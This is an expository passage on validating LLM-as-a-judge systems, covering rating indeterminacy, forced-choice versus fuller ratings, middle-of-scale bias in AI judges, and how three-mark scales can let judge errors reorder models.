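Sometimes a rater can defend two different marks for the same answer. A comment may be toxic if meant seriously and harmless if meant as a joke, and the instructions may not say how to treat such a comment. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They studied how it affects the usual way of choosing an AI judge, which is to pick the one that agrees most often with people.

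In the usual check, people and judges must each choose a single mark. Suppose that for one comment, 40% of people find only "toxic" reasonable, 30% find only "not toxic" reasonable, and 30% find both reasonable and choose between them at random. Over repeated runs, Judge A rates the marks as reasonable in the same proportions, but always picks "not toxic" when both are reasonable. Judge B never rates both marks as reasonable.

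| Rater | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Either | Forced to choose: "toxic" | Accepts "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% | 70% |
| Judge A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge B | 55% | 45% | 0% | 55% | 55% |

Judge B matches people's forced choices exactly, while Judge A's majority verdict is the opposite of theirs. But suppose a website removes comments that at least 60% of raters could reasonably call toxic. It would remove this comment if it used people's ratings or Judge A's, but leave it up if it used Judge B's.

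Guerdan and colleagues prove that you can't tell from forced choices how many raters found both marks reasonable. The remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option or let raters select every mark they find reasonable. In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine models, choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement led to results as much as 31% worse than choosing it by these fuller ratings. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge on a toxicity task by the fuller ratings but second worst by forced choices.

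These results depend on simulated human ratings. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often someone who picked one mark would also have accepted the other. They took a range of values from the AI judges, which differed widely, from 10% to 53% on a task about the fluency of summaries. The best forced-choice measure compares the full spread of ratings instead of the majority verdict. It does nearly as well as the proposed measure if the figure for people is below about 20% to 30%, so the largest errors may be uncommon in practice.

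Measuring the true figure would take little work. In the simulations, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items was almost as good as collecting them for the whole dataset.

### Do AI judges overuse the middle of the scale?

The evidence on rating scales is mixed. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites earlier work in which AI judges bunched their scores towards the center. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people's scores were more compressed than the AI judge's. When the judge gave an answer a low bias score, people rated it as more biased than the judge did, and when the judge's score was high, they rated it as slightly less biased.

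The second result comes from comparing the judge's scores with averages of human ratings, and raters had difficulty scoring individual answers consistently. As with paired answers, an average can fall in the middle just because raters disagree, so the result doesn't show that people prefer middle scores.

Average bias, another common measure, is the average difference between AI and human ratings, and it can miss a preference for the middle of the scale. If a judge rates bad answers one point too high and good answers one point too low, the average bias can be zero even though the average error is one point. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) measures both average bias and the average size of the errors. To detect a preference for the middle, researchers have to compare how often people and AI judges use each point on the scale.

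Giving a middle score is also different from judging that the evidence is divided. In the fact-checking and paired-answer tests described earlier, models often picked a side where people had chosen "conflicting" or "tie". A judge could therefore give too many 3s on a five-point scale and still use "maybe" too rarely.

Adding a middle mark makes a judge's errors harder to correct. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that with two possible marks, under mild assumptions, even a weak judge's marks can be used to rank models correctly, but that this fails with three or more. Suppose a judge using two marks accepts a share a of right answers and a smaller share f of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. A model with accuracy q then gets an average mark of f + (a − f)q, which rises with q, so more accurate models rank higher.

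With half marks, a judge's errors can change the order of two models. Suppose one model's answers are all half right, while 60% of another's are right and the rest are wrong. Their true averages are 0.50 and 0.60. If the judge's only mistake is to give full marks to 30% of half-right answers, the first model's average rises to 0.65, above the second's. A developer who wants to use half marks would need people to grade a sample of answers to find out how the judge treats the half-right ones.
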